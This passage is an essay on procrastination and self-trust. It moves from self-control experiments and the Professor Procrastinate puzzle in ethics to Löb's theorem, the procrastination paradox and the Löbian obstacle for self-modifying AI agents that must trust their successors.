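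Khan and Dhar then tested Ainslie's link directly. When students saw the choice as a single event, 46.6 percent took the cookie. When they knew they would have the same choice the next week, 90 percent did. When the experimenters also told them that today's choice was the best indicator of next week's, the figure fell to 53 percent. This suggestion removed the false hope about next week, but left students no more restrained than those who saw only a single choice. The suggestion also has the fault that Ainslie and colleagues found in Kirby and Guastello's instructions. People can evidently treat their choices as linked when someone prompts them, but many don't do so unprompted.

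### If tomorrow does not depend on today

A person who resists temptation in Ainslie's way may be fooling themselves. If tomorrow's choice will depend only on tomorrow's mood, jogging today cannot make tomorrow's jog more likely. At most, it gives welcome evidence about the kind of person one is, and causal decision theory does not count that as a reason to jog.

Ainslie and colleagues avoid this objection by supposing that the jogger believes today's decision influences her later ones. If she is right, jogging is also rational under causal decision theory. The belief may make itself true, since someone convinced that one lapse will ruin a plan is more likely to give up after a lapse. But losing the belief would then weaken the link, so learning the theory might undermine the resolve it explains. If the belief is false, she is acting on a mistake, though a useful one.

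The phone call differs from jogging because the professor doesn't have to choose again once he has called. Calling sets no precedent for this call, so what matters is how likely he is to call later if he waits today. In the worked example, he should call today if his chance of calling on any given later day is below 1/3. He can estimate that chance mostly from his record, which causal and evidential theorists can both use. If he has waited on 300 days and now feels inclined to call, he can count today as a call and still have less than a 1 percent chance of calling on any given later day, by a standard rule for estimating such chances. He should therefore call today under either theory, and his inclination to call doesn't change that.

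The advice becomes unstable only if the professor gives his present inclination far more weight than his record. Schwarz's professor does, because he has just found a good argument for calling and assumes it would move him again in the afternoon. Whether he should assume this depends on how often good arguments have moved him before.

Schwarz also notes that real procrastinators have other options, such as betting a colleague that they will make the call by four o'clock. In the worked example, the professor would call tomorrow if he had a bet on which he would lose slightly more than 1 unit by not calling. He could then play today with a loss of 2, which is less than the 2.73 he could achieve by linking his choices. Schwarz thinks that because people need such tricks, causal decision theory better describes how they behave, at least in this respect.

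Heath and Anderson similarly argue that discussions of willpower focus too much on what happens inside a person's head. In their view, self-controlled people are often those who have arranged their lives so that they seldom need willpower. This would help explain why only 15 to 20 percent of adults describe themselves as chronic procrastinators, fewer than one might expect from laboratory findings on discounting.

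### Should one accept a task one will not do?

The name of Schwarz's professor comes from an older puzzle about obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the puzzle to Holly Smith (1978), whose professor must decide whether to agree to comment on a student's paper. In the best-known version, by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986), the professor is invited to review a book.

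In *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, Chung (2019) describes a professor who is asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The worst is that he accepts and doesn't write it, because then nobody reviews the book. Declining falls in between. He is able to write the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it.

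Actualists judge an act by what would in fact happen if the agent performed it, so they think he ought to decline. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because they judge an act by whether it is part of the best course the agent could follow.

The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can lead to the worst outcome, however bad that outcome is. A friend who knew the professor well would tell him to decline. Possibilists can agree that the friend should say this without agreeing that the professor ought to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares the professor to a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell him to turn left, but he still ought to turn right. Possibilists also say that although the professor ought to accept and write the review, he ought to decline given that he won't write it.

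Critics of actualism complain that it excuses people too easily, since the professor escapes a duty merely because he would neglect it. Actualism also seems to give him two duties he can't fulfil together. He ought to decline, but he also ought to accept and write, because that would be better than declining. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer. The professor ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, he would no longer have a duty to decline, so he can still do everything he ought to do.

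In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter explain that we must also choose which options to compare, depending on the question. Accepting is worse than declining, but accepting and writing the review is better, and both comparisons can be correct. But this gives the professor two verdicts when he needs one answer to the invitation. Smith's solution is to count a future act as an option only if wanting now to do it would ensure that one did it. If nothing the professor can want or intend today would get the review written, "accept and write" is not among today's options, and he should decline.

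He could also decide by estimating how likely he is to write. Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 6, and accepting without writing 0. Then he should accept only if he is more than 60 percent likely to write. A sophisticated agent would choose this way, and the method agrees with actualism when he is certain not to write.

The puzzle can also arise outside morality. The philosopher Christopher Woodard describes someone afraid of flying who would do best to buy a plane ticket and use it, but who would not board the plane. Woodard thinks she clearly shouldn't buy the ticket, and that we should judge moral cases the same way. Possibilists can reply that she ought to buy the ticket and board, and should refrain from buying it only given that she won't board.

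Judged by the professor's present-biased preferences, the best course available to him is to play today and call tomorrow, at a cost of 2. Possibilism therefore implies that he should wait, and it implies the same every day, as the naive agent's reasoning does. Actualism implies that he should call now if he would not call later. On this view, predicting his own failure is a reason to make the call but to decline the review, because he can finish the call today, while the review depends on what he does later.

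### When choosing act by act matches planning

A sequential planner chooses its next act as the first step of the best complete plan, assuming it will carry out the rest. An agent that chooses act by act predicts its own later acts the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, asks when an evidential agent that chooses act by act would do as well as a sequential planner. Both agents are idealised learning machines with unlimited computing power.

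An agent that predicts its own acts can avoid plans it would not carry out. Wyeth imagines a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its memory and make it misbehave. A planner keeps going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own acts can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out, just as the professor can learn to turn down reviews.

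The same caution can also stop an agent from doing what is best. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" case, which another researcher suggested, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. As in the professor's case, jumping in and following through is best, staying put is second, and jumping in and not following through is worst. Unlike the professor, this agent would follow through. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0 and drowning is worth −9. The agent jumps only if it is more than 90 percent confident that it would swim, and if it never jumps, it never learns that it would have swum.

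Wyeth proposed a theorem about how much self-trust is enough. Roughly, if the agent is nearly certain that it will follow its own policy and that its surroundings will respond as they in fact do, its choices are nearly as good as the best plan. Wyeth has since added a note saying that the proof fails, because the agent can underestimate the value of acts it does not expect to take. For example, the swimmer may be almost certain, correctly, that it will stay on the island, while also believing that it would sink if it jumped. Being sure of what it will do does not prevent it from being wrong about what it would do after an act it never performs. Wyeth thinks a further assumption might repair the result, but doubts that the original version is true.

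Even if the agent could match sequential planning, this would not help someone with present bias, because a professor who trusts himself to make the phone call tomorrow has a good reason to play Farmville today.

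## The button: trusting one's later self to act

The professor puts off the call because playing is more pleasant, and the wine owner waits because the wine improves. An agent that gains nothing by waiting can also delay forever if it trusts its later self to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this case in a technical note, "The Procrastination Paradox". *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) lists the note among the results of the institute's December workshop. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use the case in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* to study computer programs that reason about later versions of themselves.

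The agent wants a button pressed at some step. A press is worth 1 whenever it comes, and no press is worth 0. At each step the agent can press or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step, with its program unchanged. It waits if it can prove that waiting will still lead to a press, and otherwise it presses.

This rule looks cautious, since the agent never waits without a proof. But the agent can reason as follows:

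1. If it waits, the next version of it will follow the same rule.
2. The next version will therefore either press, or wait because it has proved that a press will still come.
3. In the first case there is a press. In the second there is one too, because whatever the next version proves is true.
4. Waiting therefore leads to a press in either case, so the agent may wait.

The agent waits, the next version proves the same thing and waits too, and no version ever presses the button. The agent's preferences never change, no single delay makes it worse off, and pressing the button at any step would have given it everything it wanted.

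Let V be the value of waiting. If the agent's next version presses, V is 1. If the next version also waits, V is the value of its waiting, which is V again. The equation V = V is true whether V is 1 or 0, so an agent that wrongly believes waiting is worth 1 can't use it to find the error. The estimate that misled the owner of the bounded wine had the same fault.

If an agent knew that its next version would do the same thing it does now, it could see that waiting once means waiting forever. But the agents in this literature often cannot work out what their successors will do. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems in the field, concerns agents that choose without planning all their later acts, as any agent with limited computing power must. A program that rewrites itself into a more capable one cannot compute all of its successor's choices in advance, so it has to rely on some general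 fact, for example that the successor acts only on what it has proved.

### What a theory can prove about itself

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. The theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

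If an agent follows the rule above and its theory is sound, the button will be pressed. The agent waits only when it has proved that the button will be pressed later, and because its theory is sound, what it has proved is true. Otherwise it presses the button now. A problem arises when the agent itself has to prove that its theory is sound.

Theories of arithmetic can express claims about their own proofs. As an article in Inference explains, Kurt Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, much as a computer stores a program as 0s and 1s. A claim that some statement has a proof then becomes a claim about numbers. Gödel used this to show that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program could list its axioms.

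In 1955 Martin Löb proved the stronger result that if such a theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. A theory can therefore show that its own proofs of P are reliable only if it can already prove P. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

The standard proof, which Ahrenbach (2024) sets out in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, uses the self-referential sentence L, "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the theory proves that if P is provable, then P is true.

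1. If L is provable, the theory can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Combining this with L gives P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. By the assumption of trust, P is then true. So if L is provable, then P.
3. That is exactly what L states, so the theory has now proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and the theory can prove this too. Combining it with L gives P.

Gödel's result follows if P is the statement 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that the theory is consistent, so a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1.

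A theory can be consistent without being sound. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. The enlarged theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, which is false. Yet for each particular number, it proves that the number does not code one. A theory with the same defect could prove that an agent will press the button at some step and also prove, for each particular step, that the agent will wait.

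### Too much trust or too little

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with a fallback action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. For the button, the fallback is to press and the suggestion is to wait. Anyone who believes that the agent's theory is sound can see that the agent will do at least as well as its fallback.

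An agent considering whether to create a successor built the same way must make this argument itself, so its theory must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same theory, that theory proves its own soundness and is therefore inconsistent. Such a theory proves everything, including that it is fine to wait. By Löb's theorem, it also proves that every available action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible action.

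Suppose the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent. The agent can prove that its next version will either press or have a ZFC proof that a press will come. But it cannot prove that the ZFC proof would be correct, so step 3 of the reasoning fails. Without permission to wait, the agent presses. A later press would come if and only if the agent could not prove that it would. Gödel's best-known unprovable sentence is similarly true if and only if it has no proof.

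Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the lack of self-trust as ZFC's solution to the paradox. But it also stops the agent from approving harmless successors, even exact copies of itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle appears in ordinary situations. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant uses the same theory and reports that it has proved the statement the machine needs before it may act. The machine knows only that the statement is provable, so it has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

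*Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that proves a difficult statement, writes it in a notebook, and finds a week later that it can't rely on the note. Similarly, many proof-based agents with a strict safety requirement would prefer to destroy themselves because they can't prove that they will remain safe.

Fallenstein and Soares find two such problems in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that rewriting is better. The machine cannot prove that a successor using the same theory would be reliable. It also cannot prove that any rewrite would be strictly better than continuing unchanged, because it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. A machine with an inconsistent theory can verify any policy, so it might by luck verify the best one.

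### An endless chain of trust

One way around Löb's theorem is to give each version of the agent a different theory, so that no theory has to prove its own soundness. Version 0 uses a theory T₀ that proves T₁ sound, version 1 uses T₁, which proves T₂ sound, and so on forever. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a sequence like this and that its theories are consistent but unsound.

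Armstrong and Fallenstein then proved that every sequence of this kind has the same defect: all its theories have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a collection of objects that satisfies the theory's axioms. The standard model of arithmetic contains just 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also contains further "numbers", each larger than every ordinary number. A theory with only nonstandard models is not true of the ordinary numbers, so it is unsound.

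When version 0 considers waiting, T₀ proves that version 1 will either press the button or have a T₁ proof that a later version will press it. T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound, so it proves that some later version will press the button, and version 0 waits. The same reasoning applies to every later version, so no version ever presses it, and T₀ has proved something false. If T₀ is consistent, it has models, but in them the press comes at a step later than every ordinary step.

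The argument assumes that the list of theories is definable in arithmetic, as is any list that a program can generate. An agent that has to build its successors needs such a list.

The chain avoids inconsistency, but it leads to the endless delay that the agent with ZFC avoids. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* makes the more general point that the strongest remedies for a lack of self-trust lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination.

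### Certain of a press that never comes

Assigning probabilities to statements does not by itself remove the problem. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a logic that does this, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein showed that it allows the same endless delay. Jessica Taylor gives a simpler version in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*.

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above a given threshold. The program may consult the oracle too, so an agent can ask about other agents that are asking about it. When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may give either answer, which keeps its answers from contradicting each other.

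Taylor assumes one agent for each step. Each agent must press if the probability of a later press is below 1, and may press or not if it is exactly 1. Suppose the probability of a press at step 5 or later were below 1. The probability of a press after step 5 would then also be below 1, so the agent at step 5 would have to press. That would make the probability of a press at step 5 or later equal to 1, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to every step, so the probability of a press at or after any given step must be 1.

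But once every agent is certain that a later one will press the button, none of them has to press it, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if nobody ever does. The program for "a press at this step or later" is defined by the present agent's choice and the same program for the next step. If every agent waits, each of these programs must have the same probability as the next, and a probability of 1 at every step meets this requirement, as does a probability of 0.

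The agents are causal decision theorists who agree with each other and with the oracle, and none can find a mistake by comparing its belief with the next agent's. Their false belief, unlike Akerlof's daily plan to post the box, doesn't conflict with anything they expect at any particular step.

### Giving the agent less to trust

The simplest repair lets the agent trust a finite chain of successors, each using a weaker theory than the last. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus axioms for the soundness of ZFC, let T₂ be T₁ plus axioms for the soundness of T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. These theories are all consistent if ZFC plus a standard assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent.

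The agent with T₇ waits because it can prove that its successor will make sure the button is pressed. The next six versions wait for the same reason. The eighth uses ZFC, cannot justify waiting, and presses. The limited stock of trust therefore has the same effect as a deadline. But the agent can create successors only seven times before the stock runs out, which Fallenstein and Soares consider unsatisfactory, and a larger stock only postpones the problem.

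Fallenstein's alternative is an infinite chain of theories in which each proves the consistency of the next, rather than its soundness. Each theory Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular n, a simple check shows that n codes no such proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that no number codes such a proof, because that would prove ZFC consistent.

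If ZFC contained a contradiction, the chain of trust would end at the first number that coded one. The theory at that number would be no stronger than Peano arithmetic, and only finitely many theories would come before it. Fallenstein uses this fact to prove that if ZFC is consistent, all the theories in the chain are consistent. They are then also sound, because their extra axioms are true.

If an agent knows that its successor's theory is consistent, it can trust the theory's proofs of one kind of statement, that something never happens. Suppose the world is one that a computer could simulate, and the successor proves that its plan will never destroy the world. If the plan did destroy the world, it would do so at some particular time, and the theory could prove that by calculation, so the theory would contradict itself.

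This reasoning does not work for "the button will eventually be pressed". If that statement is false, no calculation would refute it at any particular time, because the press might still come later. So the agent cannot use its successor's proof of a later press as a reason to wait. This limit on trust blocks the paradox but still lets the agent approve an unlimited series of successors that pursue "never" goals.

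Fallenstein also shows that although each theory in the chain proves slightly less than the one before, from some point on they all have the same strength by a standard measure. An agent could therefore keep creating successors without becoming much weaker at mathematics. It would still have to change its theory each time, and *Vingean Reflection* notes that it would want to rewrite itself whenever it examined its own code.

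Discounting lets this limited trust handle more goals. Suppose the agent gives each future step a weight, and the weights have a finite sum. It can then show that one action is at least as good as another by proving that, however far ahead it calculates, what the second action has earned never exceeds what the first has earned plus the most the first could still earn. This is a "never" statement, so the agent can trust a successor's proof of it.

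Discounting also removes the circularity from the button problem. If each step of delay multiplies the value of the press by 0.9, an agent that always waits has V = 0.9V, and the only solution is 0. Pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent presses. But like the wine owner, an agent that doesn't care about timing has no reason to adopt a discount factor. Taylor raises a similar doubt about goals in general. If very late events hardly matter, then a wonderful civilisation that lasts long enough before dying out must be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

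### Does the paradox depend on infinite time?

A commenter on Taylor's post finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems and real agents are unlikely to face them. Endless delay at the button depends on unlimited time. If the agent knows that step 100 is the last, it presses by then, because a consistent theory cannot be wrong about what happens by a fixed date. As with the wine, a small risk of loss at each step, such as a 1 percent chance that the agent breaks down, also ends the delay.

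Full self-trust fails even with a deadline. A theory that proves its own soundness is inconsistent, so it proves every statement, including that the agent may safely wait at step 100. The Löbian obstacle also remains when proof length is limited. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs up to a certain length, the only ones a real program can search for.

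Its main application shows that circular reasoning can lead to a true conclusion. Two programs must each choose whether to cooperate, and each cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Although each choice depends on the other, the bounded theorem implies that both programs find such proofs and cooperate, which makes the conclusion true. At the button, however, an agent that finds a proof of a later press responds by waiting. If every version does so, nobody presses the button and the conclusion is false.

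Another commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the reasoning is invalid because it passes from agent to agent without reaching a base case, where some agent presses the button. If the ordering had to end, as it would with a finite number of agents, some agent would press it. The commenter is right that the missing base case is the problem, but every agent's proof in the endless chain is valid given its axioms, none of which requires a base case. A good theory of self-trust must include one, and the commenter doesn't explain how to do that without limiting the number of successors in advance.

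A reply in the same discussion, which its author attributes to Soares, is that a person immediately sees that someone has to press the button now if each step is the same. A formal system that misses this leaves out part of how people reason about infinite cases, and perhaps something that matters elsewhere. This makes the button a reasonable test, even if no real agent will ever face it. Several carefully designed systems have failed it, so the mistake is evidently easy to make.

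*Self-referential theories* (2020) partly shows how much self-knowledge is possible without such errors. A true theory can state, one theorem at a time, that what it proves is true, and also that some program lists its theorems. Alternatively, a truthful machine can know its own code exactly if it doesn't also have to know that it is truthful. The paper extends these results to families of true theories, usually arranged in an order with no infinite descending sequence. An agent at the button needs both kinds of knowledge to justify waiting, because it must know which program its successor will run and that the program's proofs are correct.

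### Later work on self-trust

Weaver's remedy is to let the machine act on statements that are assertible, a weaker condition than being true. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect justification for asserting it. In Weaver's system, every true statement is assertible, but the system does not assume in general that assertible statements are true. Without that assumption, Löb's argument does not go through, and the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible.

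The machine may then act if it proves that a statement is assertible, or that it is assertible that the statement is assertible, and so on. This is safe for statements about ordinary numbers, because Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false one to be assertible, at any number of layers. Such a proof could therefore never make an agent at the button wait forever. However, *Vingean Reflection* finds that a closely related proposal by Weaver solves the notebook problem but leaves the original obstacle in place. An agent that watches a copy of itself act can tell that the copy has a proof with some number of layers, but not how many, so it can't complete a proof of its own.

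Perhaps an agent should not always be able to rely on a copy of itself. A commenter on *Vingean Reflection* imagines a reliable predictor telling an agent that it is about to take a certain action. The agent takes only actions it has proved safe, so it concludes that this one must be safe, and takes it. It would reason the same way about any action the predictor named. The commenter therefore wants some particular version of the agent to have checked each decision. The post's author answers by requiring that the copy decided without imitating anyone. This requirement would also rule out the endless delay at the button, where every version relies on a check that no version has made.

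Ahrenbach shows that the obstacle also affects standard logics of knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem holds for any reasoner that can consider sentences about its own beliefs, draws the consequences of what it believes, believes every theorem of its logic, and, whenever it believes something, believes that it does. The most common logic of belief also assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, but together these assumptions imply that it does. In the most common logic of knowledge, they imply that the agent knows every statement, true or false. Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics with weaker axioms. The results mean that the usual idealisation of trust in one's own later reasoning is incoherent. They don't show that people are wrong to trust their later reasoning, since no person believes every theorem of logic.

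In *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025), an agent approves its successors by proving that they will have safety proofs, instead of proving directly that they will be safe. Researchers call an agent "tiling" if it can approve successors built like itself. This approach suits a safety requirement that each version can check before it acts, but it seems less suited to the button, because an endless series of versions could each have a proof that the next will have a proof, without any of them ever pressing it.

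Other recent work replaces proofs with expected value. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* reports a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, if its initial probabilities are coherent and it knows all logical truths. Such an agent would know that a policy of always waiting never leads to a press, so it would not make the mistake in the button problem. But assuming that the agent knows all logical truths removes the original difficulty of trusting a successor whose reasoning one cannot fully work out. The paper tries to weaken this assumption for agents that learn over time.

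*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that an agent might trust itself if it used revisable estimates instead of proofs, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to such estimates. It adds that investigating this properly requires a clearer idea of how such an estimator would work. Abram Demski is now studying when one logical inductor should trust another, according to his profile from MATS, a research training programme. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that gradually improves its probabilities for mathematical statements. In Demski's model, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI.
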